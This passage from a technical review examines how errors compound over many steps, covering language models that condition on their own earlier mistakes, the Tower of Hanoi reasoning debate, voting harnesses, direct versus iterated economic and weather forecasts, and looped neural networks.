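Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total does not explain the fall. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a fully correct history, so length alone accounts for some of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

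Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that because language models learn to produce likely continuations, a history full of mistakes makes them more likely to make further mistakes. The effect persisted in models with over 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

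Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it cannot explain why so few runs are error-free. It matters for tasks in which a model could recover from a mistake or still do useful work after one. The team also read published records of failed runs by language-model agents. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

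Two changes reduced the effect. The first was to show the model only its most recent turns, so that fewer old mistakes remained in its context. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not for tasks that depend on earlier details. The second was to use models trained to reason in writing before each answer. Qwen3 models trained this way were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they were presumably adding up the whole list again. If so, they avoided the problem by not using their earlier outputs, rather than by becoming better at using them.

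Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested managed more than about six words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps. The numbers can be added in any order, so the task does not require thousands of sequential steps, but every lookup and addition still has to be right.

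### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same kind of failure led to a well-known argument about whether language models reason at all. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of n disks, ordered by size, from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

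Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models trained to reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, began to fail at around 8, and then dropped to almost zero. All the models showed a similar collapse at some puzzle size. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps and may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

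*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, appeared within days. One of its objections, that the models scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles, is plainly correct. The study's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, so impossible puzzles do not account for all the failures.

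Lawsen's point about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most models collapsed before 9. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, citing an output that ends the list early with the explanation that continuing would make it too long. That may explain some failures, but nobody has counted how many.

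Lawsen also applied the pⁿ formula to a 10-disk solution, which is about 10,000 tokens long. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would complete it correctly only 37% of the time. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, but there were few trials.

The models can write a program that carries out the method, but their move lists show that they cannot reliably apply it themselves for hundreds of moves. Sinha and colleagues distinguish between having a method and executing it, and argue that the study measured execution, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, which supports this argument. If they could already produce the algorithm, supplying it would not make their individual moves more accurate.

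One result does not fit a constant error rate. Claude made its first mistake around move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the top 10 disks to the final peg, so a model following it would make the same first 1,023 moves as in the 10-disk puzzle. Something other than the difficulty of the moves must have changed, perhaps the way the model approached a puzzle with a very long solution.

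### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in written reasoning. Their harness called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the arrangement it would produce. The harness passed these to the next call and left out everything earlier.

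The team first measured the error rate on single moves and found that it changed little as the number of disks grew, as one would expect if each call involves only a small, fresh problem. But the rate was still on the order of one in a thousand, so a single chain of calls would typically fail after about a thousand moves.

The harness therefore called the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins with probability

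1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that every move is right:

| Required lead k | 1% error per call | 0.1% error per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The harness completed the puzzle without an error when it required a lead of three votes at each step. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

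Voting works best on small steps, because two calls will usually agree on a single move but seldom produce identical lists of a thousand moves. The team calculated that the cost of a reliable solution grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Besides supplying computation, training signals and clean restatements, splitting a task can therefore create points at which a program can check the work.

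The formula assumes that errors on different calls are independent, and here they were not. If they had been, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. This happened on many more, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The team reduced the problem by discarding replies that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted. Among replies longer than about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was wrong, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

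Sinha and colleagues also used voting on every turn, but it helped their models very little, probably because voting removes only errors that vary between samples. If the model makes the same mistake each time it reads the same long history, more samples will not correct it. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a short prompt, which probably made errors rarer and more varied.

An ordinary program can solve the puzzle instantly, and in this harness people divided the task and supplied the strategy. (A later section covers whether models can do this themselves.) The result is about execution, and shows that a model that would almost certainly fail alone can be part of a system that carries out a million dependent steps.

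### Is there a limit at 19 to 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claim that transformers that reason in writing hit a limit on tasks that require tracking a state exactly. (This is Dongxin Guo, not the Shaoyang Guo of the cellular automata study.) In their main test, a model has to turn one ordering of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, the depth at which accuracy drops to 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

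They explain the limit with an error rate that grows along the chain. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error of about 2% per step plus another 0.1 percentage points for every step already taken. The chance of a perfect chain of d steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which reaches 50% at d ≈ 22. With a constant 2% error, it would reach 50% at about 35. The growing part is what makes the claim stronger than ordinary compounding, because even a model with almost no error at the start would drop to 50% by step 37 if its error grew at the same rate.

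The evidence for growth is statistical, and it is hard to interpret in the main test because deeper problems need longer lists of items as well as more steps. The team reports limits in the same range on other tasks, such as simulating a finite automaton, where the list of operations is given and the number of states does not grow with depth. This makes it less likely that list length or the search for moves fully explains the limits.

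The proposed cause is that attention spreads over more and more text, so the model retrieves its latest state less precisely. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both change with depth, so the correlation is weak evidence of causation. The team estimates that one layer of attention could carry over 18,000 bits, and specifying an ordering of 16 items takes only 44, so capacity is not the obstacle. They leave open how their capacity theorem relates to the growing error.

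The paper's best argument that training cannot remove the limit is that training on 5,000 ideal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on problems deeper than 20 steps. But the test used only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and more data or a larger model might do better. The network's design also doesn't easily explain why o3-mini has a higher limit than o3, the larger model.

Results from other tasks do not fit a general limit in this range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on 31-move Hanoi puzzles and made its first mistake at around move 100 on larger ones, while its successor Claude Opus 4.5 has a measured limit of 27 swaps. Memory may have helped with Hanoi, which is a famous puzzle, but it could not have helped with Sinha and colleagues' randomly generated sums, on which DeepSeek-R1 added over 100 numbers, compared with its limit of 29 here. For GPT-5 to add 2,176 numbers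 correctly 80% of the time, its error rate would have to grow at least 10,000 times more slowly than GPT-4o's.

Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or any model newer than Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe those results as lower bounds. The figures of 19 to 31 are best read as measurements of particular models on particular tasks, and they depend on the choice of a 50% threshold. For 95% reliability, the same formula puts GPT-4o's limit between two and three steps.

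A thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and calls the limit a wall, although its own example shows that the limit can move. At an error rate of 3% per step, an unaided chain of 12 steps fails 31% of the time. According to the thesis, redundant checks reduce this to about 3% if the errors are independent.

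## When is a direct forecast better than an iterated one?

A direct forecast tends to be better when the one-step model has the wrong form and there is enough data to learn to predict several steps ahead at once. Otherwise an iterated forecast is usually better, even though it feeds its own errors back in. This holds for economic statistics and for weather up to about two weeks ahead. Further ahead, the evidence is mixed.

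A program can round an automaton's cells to exact values before feeding them back, but it can't do this with temperatures or prices. Every step of a learned forecast is slightly off, so we should measure how large the error becomes, not the chance pⁿ that all n steps are right.

### Learning 0.95 instead of 0.9

An iterated forecast applies a one-step model h times. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon h, trained to predict the value h steps later directly.

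Suppose each value in a series is 0.9 times the last, plus a random disturbance. After ten steps, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of the starting value remains on average. An iterated model that has learned a factor of 0.95 predicts 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An error of less than 6% in the one-step factor has become an error of 72% in the ten-step factor. A direct model estimates the ten-step factor from pairs of values ten steps apart, so it doesn't compound a one-step error.

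Whether this is a good argument for direct forecasts depends on where the 0.95 came from. The cause may be too little data. With 100 observations, an estimate of the factor 0.9 is typically off by about 0.04, so 0.95 would not be unusual. By the standard large-sample formulas, raising such an estimate to the tenth power gives a ten-step factor with a typical error of about 0.17, while estimating that factor directly gives a typical error of about 0.24. The direct estimate is less accurate because its pairs overlap and share most of their random disturbances, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of separate pairs would.

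The other possible cause is a model of the wrong form. Suppose the underlying value follows the 0.9 rule, but each measurement adds fresh noise that makes up a fifth of the total variance. The best factor for predicting one measurement from the last is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For ten steps, the best factor is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, because the noise in the starting measurement dilutes the forecast only once. Iterating 0.72 ten times repeats that dilution at every step and gives 0.04. More data would not help, because 0.72 is already the best one-step factor. A direct model would learn 0.28. A better one-step model would in effect do the same if it used several past measurements to average out the noise.

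Iteration uses data efficiently but compounds errors in the one-step model. Direct forecasts avoid this compounding, but their estimates are noisier. They can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, separate models might put unemployment at 5% in eleven months and 7% in twelve, with no plausible path between the two.

Iterating can also bias a forecast when a step is nonlinear. If the next value is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the following step squares it, the average outcome is 5, but squaring the average forecast gives 4. The review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that iterated forecasts from nonlinear models have a bias that remains however much data there is, and that forecasters often prefer direct forecasts for such models. Simulating many possible paths and averaging only at the end avoids this particular bias. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*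 (2025) finds that iteration can reduce bias as well as amplify variance, depending on the data and on how nonlinear the step is.

### 170 economic series

Theorists used to lean towards direct forecasts, because simple models of the economy almost certainly have the wrong form. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two approaches on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. Their models predicted each value as a weighted sum of 4 past values, 12 past values, or a number chosen by one of two statistical criteria, which gave four iterated methods and four direct ones. For each month from 1979 (later for some series), they re-estimated the models using only data from before the forecast.

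The first row of this table gives the share of series for which one of the iterated methods had the smallest error, counting ties. The other rows divide the mean squared error of the direct forecast by that of the iterated forecast, so a number below 1 favours the direct one:

| | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated method best | 70% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
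| All series, 4 past values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Prices, wages and money, 4 past values | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 past values | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Iterated forecasts outperformed direct ones more often as the horizon grew, the opposite of what one would expect if multiplied errors were the main problem. The differences were mostly small. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that the direct models' noisier estimates outweigh their robustness. As a check, they looked at the second half of the test period, when the models had more data to learn from, and found that the direct forecasts improved slightly.

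Direct forecasts were clearly better only for prices, wages and money, and only when the one-step model used few past values. These series seem to depend on values from far back, as a slow trend with added noise would, much like the measurement example above. Giving the one-step model 12 past values removed the advantage, so the direct forecasts had been making up for a poor one-step model.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, similarly conclude from theory and simulations that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, but that direct forecasts may do better when the model has the wrong form.

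### Seven calls or 28

Weather networks have millions of weights and train on decades of global data, so the economic result may not apply to them. Most of them train on ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather.

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of steps in Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* by training four separate networks to predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. To reach any horizon, a program always uses the longest step that fits. A 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one six-hour step and two one-hour steps. A seven-day forecast takes 7 calls, compared with 28 for a six-hour network and 168 for a one-hour network. When the team ran single networks repeatedly on data from March 2018, errors built up dramatically with one-hour steps and much more slowly with 24-hour steps.

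The system therefore forecasts directly up to a day ahead and iterates beyond that. Bi and colleagues did not train for longer jumps because these were much harder to learn, and their network struggled with a jump of 28 days. In the published version, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023), they acknowledge that switching between networks can make a forecast inconsistent from one hour to the next.

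In five-day forecasts of a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, Pangu-Weather had an error of 296.7, compared with 333.7 for the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and 462.5 for FourCastNet, an earlier network with six-hour steps. Pangu-Weather's use of fewer steps explains only part of its advantage over FourCastNet, because it also models height as a third dimension.

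Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a single network that forecasts six hours ahead, and adapts its training to iterated forecasting. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, first trained the network to predict one step. They then ran it on its own outputs, increasing the rollout one step at a time to 12 steps (three days), and trained it on the average error over the whole rollout. This trains the network on inputs that contain its own errors, and makes errors several steps ahead count in training, as they do for a direct model.

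GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of 252 combinations of variable and horizon, although it needs four times as many calls to reach day seven. Pangu-Weather won only at 6 and 12 hours ahead, on the measure used in the five-day comparison above. This shows that a system with more steps can have smaller errors, but it does not settle which strategy is better, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

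A cleaner comparison is between versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. Longer rollouts made forecasts more accurate at long horizons and less accurate at short ones. Lam and colleagues suggest combining several versions, using each for the horizons where it is most accurate.

### Half a storm in two places

Some of the gain from training on rollouts comes from blurring. Suppose a storm with a wind speed of 20 is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the other will be calm. A forecast that picks one town is either exactly right or wrong by 20 in both, so its expected total squared error is (0 + 800)/2 = 400. A forecast of 10 in both towns always has a total squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though the wind speed will not be 10 in either town.

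Lam and colleagues checked how much blurring matters by fitting the best possible blurring filter to GraphCast and to ECMWF's most accurate single forecast. GraphCast was better on 90% of 1,380 targets without the filter and on 88% with both forecasts filtered. Even after they blurred the versions of GraphCast trained on shorter rollouts, the versions trained on longer ones had lower errors at long horizons, so rollout training evidently teaches the network something besides blurring.

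Rollout training does remove detail from forecasts. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) finds that it makes a regional model's forecasts vary significantly less than the actual weather, for every variable tested. Direct forecasts lose detail for the same reason if they minimise average error, so this loss doesn't favour either strategy. Newer systems often avoid it by generating many detailed forecasts that differ from each other.

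### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Iteration is now the usual method. *ArchesWeatherGen* describes the standard procedure as training a network to predict 6 to 24 hours ahead and then applying it repeatedly. Researchers still disagree about whether direct or iterated forecasts are better several weeks ahead, where the details of the starting weather matter less.

Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, expected direct forecasts to win at this range and found the opposite. They compared strategies using the same basic network, which takes a week of weather and predicts later weeks. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual departures from normal, averaged over temperature, pressure and rainfall:

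| Strategy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, separate model for each week | 0.620 | 0.299 | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| Direct, one model told which week to predict | 0.422 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| Iterated, trained on single steps only | 0.620 | 0.295 | 0.176 | 0.155 |
| Iterated, then trained on its own rollouts | 0.609 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.219 |

Dong and Mengaldo attribute the result partly to training data, since a separate model for each week learns from only one kind of example. But the iterated model outperformed the separate models only after rollout training, in which it learns from its own outputs. Before that, it did no better than they did in any week, and by week 6 it was clearly worse.

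What the network feeds back also matters. This network predicts and feeds back an internal summary of the next week, and separate components turn that summary into the forecast. When the team had it predict and feed back full weather maps instead, it did better in week 1 (0.623 after rollout training), but its score fell to 0.120 by week 6. The team attributes this to the network having to account for details that nobody can forecast weeks ahead.

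Two other studies favour iteration. In *Prithvi-Precip* (2026), an iterated rainfall model beat a direct one at all horizons on every measure except bias. The iterated model was trained on 36-hour rollouts, and it increasingly underestimated rainfall beyond 36 hours. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared an iterated model with direct ones for horizons of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps. The direct models were better only at very short horizons. Chaining the direct models, as Pangu-Weather does, worked badly because each model received inputs unlike those it was trained on.

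The main result favouring direct forecasts comes from *Symmetric Composition of Anisotropic Operators for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Forecasting* (2026), in which a direct model beat an iterated version of itself on every variable when the target was the average weather over weeks 3–4 or weeks 5–6. An iterated model has to produce all the weather in between, and the average then discards most of it. Dong and Mengaldo's model may avoid this disadvantage because it moves a week at a time and needs only six steps.

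The biggest obstacle to direct forecasts at this range is a shortage of examples. Forty years of weather contain about 58,000 six-hour steps but only about 520 separate four-week periods. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) addressed this by simulating about 15,000 years of weather with an iterated network. They trained a direct network on 11,000 of those years to predict the average for a week about four weeks ahead, replacing 112 six-hour steps with one.

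The direct network began to memorise its examples when trained on only 40 simulated years. Training on all 11,000 years reduced its error score for temperature by 14%. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 40 years' worth of examples drawn from across the whole simulation worked better than 100 consecutive years. Learning from an iterated model's simulation, followed by further training on real weather, made the direct network about as good as ECMWF's system at this range.

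### Repairs from learned simulators

Networks that simulate fluids and other physical systems often run for many steps, and there are ways to train them to handle their own errors with less computation. One is the pushforward trick, from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (2022). *Autoregressive Renaissance in Neural PDE Solvers* (2023) explains that training runs the network for two steps but adjusts the weights using only the second. The first step's output, which contains the network's typical error, becomes the second step's input.

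As in scheduled sampling, the target is the true later state even though the input is slightly wrong. In a smooth physical system, unlike the Game of Life, this can train the network to correct small errors. Dong and Mengaldo's rollout training does this over six steps, which raised the correlation at week 6 from 0.155 to 0.219 but lowered it at week 1 from 0.620 to 0.609.

The 2022 work also introduced temporal bundling, in which each call predicts several successive states together, so errors pass back into the network fewer times. *TB-Transolver* (2026) reports that bundling made training up to 29 times faster without loss of accuracy, but that it stops working when the states in a bundle have too little in common.

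PDE-Refiner, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses more computation at each step. Fine details contribute little to the average error, so ordinary training fits them poorly, and the resulting errors can spread over a long rollout. PDE-Refiner makes a first prediction, adds a little noise to it, and has the network estimate and remove the noise. It repeats this with different amounts of noise so that the network also learns to predict the fine details accurately, as *Zero-Shot Uncertainty Quantification using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) describes. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), three rounds of refinement are enough to make rollouts substantially more stable.

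In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026), PDE-Refiner had a median error of 0.640 over steps 50 to 90 of a rollout, compared with 1.895 for a standard network called a U-Net. But a Fourier neural operator, which works with waves of different lengths, reached 0.201 without refinement. The ranking was the same for all three ways of allocating the training data. However, the set-ups differed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of refinement.

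### A perfect model with an imperfect start

All of these repairs reduce the error that the model adds at each step. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, forecasts also fail for another reason, which is that small errors in the starting measurements grow even if the model is perfect. Let e be the starting error, d the new error that the model adds at each step, and J the factor by which the system multiplies small differences per step. If these stay constant, the error after h steps is about

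Jʰe + d(1 + J + J² + … + Jʰ⁻¹).

In the series with a factor of 0.9, J is 0.9. After ten steps, the starting error has shrunk to 0.35e and the model's errors add up to 6.5d. If J were 1.2, the starting error would grow to 6.2e and the model's errors would add up to 26d.

Martin and colleagues separated the two terms by treating one run of their iterated network as the true weather and using the same network to forecast it. This made d zero, so a forecast from an exact start would have been perfect. They then added a starting error of 65 to the large-scale weather measure. After seven days the error had grown to 521, about the same as that of ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

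A direct model can learn to predict the range of likely outcomes instead of projecting forward from a single wrong starting point, although it cannot recover information that the starting measurements lack. In the same experiment, the direct network's average forecast for day seven had a smaller error than the iterated network's, even though the iterated network had the exact rule. Running the iterated network from many slightly different starts did not eliminate this difference, because the starts were all spread around the same wrong point.

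Learned models may also understate chaos. Martin and colleagues cite Selz and Craig's finding that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors. Their network has a similar weakness, so they needed a starting error of 65, about three times the error of ECMWF's forecast after six hours. An iterated model can therefore look stable partly because it gets the physics wrong.

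For weather over the next several days, an iterated model trained on its own rollouts is the better choice, because the starting state still determines much of what happens and short steps provide plenty of training data. A direct model becomes more attractive when the target is an average several weeks away and simulations or long records can supply enough examples. With a few hundred monthly observations, as in economics, iterating is usually better, using a one-step model that takes more past observations as input.

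## Can the feedback happen inside the network?

Feedback can happen inside the network, and it often helps on tasks that repeat one step. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, which gives it more sequential computation without producing intermediate text. Whether it uses the extra rounds to carry out the steps of a task depends heavily on how it was trained. In one comparison from September 2026, a looped network correctly predicted 66% of Game of Life boards several steps ahead, while another that did a similar amount of computation predicted 7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops some of its layers, can chain about four or five facts without written reasoning, but better pretraining may explain much of this ability.

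### Rounds instead of tokens

A looped network starts from some initial state s₀ and applies the same block of layers, F, in every round:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, x)

Here x is the input, which the network usually receives again in each round so that the state doesn't have to preserve it. After the last round, the network turns its state into an answer. For example, F could update the running parity of 1011 by one bit per round, reaching the answer after four rounds. Four layers applied eight times do as much sequential work as an ordinary 32-layer network but have only an eighth as many layer weights to store.

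Writing a result down and reading it back also adds sequential computation. It differs from looping inside the network mainly in what gets passed on. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A looped transformer keeps a state at every position in the text, and a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. The transformer can therefore carry forward several possible results at once, or a result that no single word describes.

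When the feedback stays inside the network, the state is no longer restated cleanly each round. If each round multiplies small deviations in the state by 1.1, they are 117 times as large after 50 rounds. If the factor is 0.9, they shrink to 0.5% of their original size. Training can push F towards shrinking deviations, but it may not, whereas converting the state to a symbol removes small deviations every time. This is probably why Altabaa and colleagues' looped network held up better on large problems when it converted its state to symbols between rounds.

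Looping doesn't provide step supervision either. A researcher can write out the correct intermediate results of a sum, but nobody knows in advance which list of 4,096 numbers would be correct, so training usually relies on only the final answer.

### Longer inputs than in training

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Ying Fan and colleagues tested looped networks on inputs longer than those used in training. They chose tasks such as parity, copying and addition, which a network can solve by repeating a short operation enough times. The number of rounds grew with input length, and the network received a target only after the last round. After training on strings of up to 20 digits, the network found the parity of strings twice as long almost perfectly. Ordinary transformers of fixed depth did much worse on the longer strings.

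By contrast, Bibin and Dereventsov found that a tiny network fed its own output never learned three steps of the Game of Life from the final board alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Fan and colleagues trained on strings of many lengths. The target for a very short string comes after very few rounds, and each extra digit moves it one round later, so together the examples supply something close to a target for each step. The training also supplied the right number of rounds for each length, which is a strong hint about the method.

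Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues compared looped transformers with deeper ordinary ones in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). On tasks such as adding a list of numbers, a network of k layers looped L times nearly matched an ordinary network of kL layers, and did far better than k layers applied once. They also proved that a looped transformer with suitable weights can imitate T steps of written reasoning in T loops.

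They then trained language models of up to about a billion weights. The looped models were worse at predicting text than ordinary models of the same total depth, unsurprisingly, since they had fewer weights. They also lagged behind on tests of memorised facts, but they came close to the ordinary models on reasoning tests such as mathematical word problems, and sometimes beat them. Looping therefore seems to help with reasoning more than a model's skill at predicting text would suggest, which matters for explaining Astra's results.

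### Looping a language model

The best-known large experiment is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens in 2025. Its first two layers convert the text into an internal form, the next four run in a loop, and the last two produce the next token. During training, the number of rounds varied randomly around an average of 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Huginn can run for 64 rounds, which makes 260 layers.

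The benefit of more rounds depends on the task. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Huginn's scores levelled off after about eight rounds, while its scores in school mathematics and programming kept improving. But Huginn can also write out its reasoning, so this doesn't mean the rounds replaced written steps. Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked inside the model for intermediate results of arithmetic problems and found only limited evidence of them (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025). When the model had to answer without writing, extra rounds improved its results slightly, but it remained far behind models that wrote out their steps.

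Later large models have used fewer rounds. Ouro, from 2025, applies its layers four times, and Loopie, a 20-billion-weight model from July 2026, applies its layers twice. Ouro's developers found in controlled experiments that looped networks store about as many facts per weight as ordinary ones but combine them better. This agrees with the earlier two-hop experiments, in which sharing weights between lower and upper layers helped small networks combine facts.

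Normally, a language model's last internal state determines a token, and the token becomes the next input. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the token and sends the state itself back through the whole network as the next input. Hao and colleagues call such a state a continuous thought. They first trained GPT-2 on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting with the first step.

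The comparisons with other versions show how much each part contributes. ProsQA is a set of logic questions that require finding a path through statements like "every A is a B":

| Version of GPT-2 | School mathematics | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes its steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written steps removed in stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
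| Written steps removed in stages, fixed filler | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, almost all the improvement over the answer-only version came from the staged training. The version with no thoughts scored within two percentage points of Coconut, so feeding back the state hardly mattered. It mattered more on mathematics, where replacing fixed filler with continuous thoughts raised accuracy from 24.1% to 34.1%. The filler gave the model extra positions to compute at but no result to pass on.

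In the last row, without the stages, the same feedback left the model slightly worse than one that answered immediately. The written steps acted as step supervision early in training, much as they did when Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 to multiply. The model apparently needed that practice before it could use its own states.

### What makes the small recursive models work?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drew attention because it did well on hard puzzles despite having only 27 million weights. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. HRM has two looped modules, and the fast one updates its state several times for each update of the slow one. Wang and colleagues modelled this arrangement on the brain and credited it with much of HRM's success.

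The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined the model later that year and found that it scored 32% on hidden puzzles. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, changing nothing else, performance stayed within about five percentage points of the original's. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that the original paper said little about. In this loop, the model produces an answer, keeps its internal state, and tries again several times. Training compares every attempt with the correct answer. According to the foundation's figures, scoring every attempt raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-module design raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

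In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau used this finding to build a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single two-layer module with 7 million weights. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% on very hard Sudoku puzzles, where HRM scored 55%. The biggest improvement on Sudoku came from using more of the updates in each attempt to adjust the weights during training. HRM uses only the last ones, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau restricted TRM in a similar way, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

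Scoring every attempt differs from the step supervision discussed so far because the target is always the final answer rather than an intermediate result. It rewards the network for being right as early as possible. That suits Sudoku, where a partly correct grid is a useful start for the next attempt. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, described in the first section, the same kind of scoring did harm by encouraging early guesses.

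### Game of Life boards, k steps ahead

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained these models under common conditions and added a test with a known number of steps. The network receives a Game of Life board and a number k, and must output the board after k steps. The starting boards are up to 17 cells on a side, with about 40% of cells alive, and k is at most 50. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

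The comparison includes the Universal Reasoning Model (URM), a 2025 design similar to TRM that also mixes information between neighbouring positions. The second column gives the number of layers that each network applies in one attempt:

| Network | Layers per attempt | Game of Life | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 8 | 8.2% | 18.3% |
| HRM | 24 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| TRM | 42 | 7.1% | 87.4% |
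| URM | 42 | 55.4% | 77.6% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 48 | 66.1% | 98.4% |

The looped networks can make up to 16 attempts, while the ordinary transformer answers once. Having too few layers could easily explain the transformer's low score on the Game of Life, since Burtsev's transformers needed about seven to predict three steps of a simpler automaton. But TRM applies more than five times as many layers in a single attempt and still did no better than the ordinary transformer, so sequential computation was not enough.

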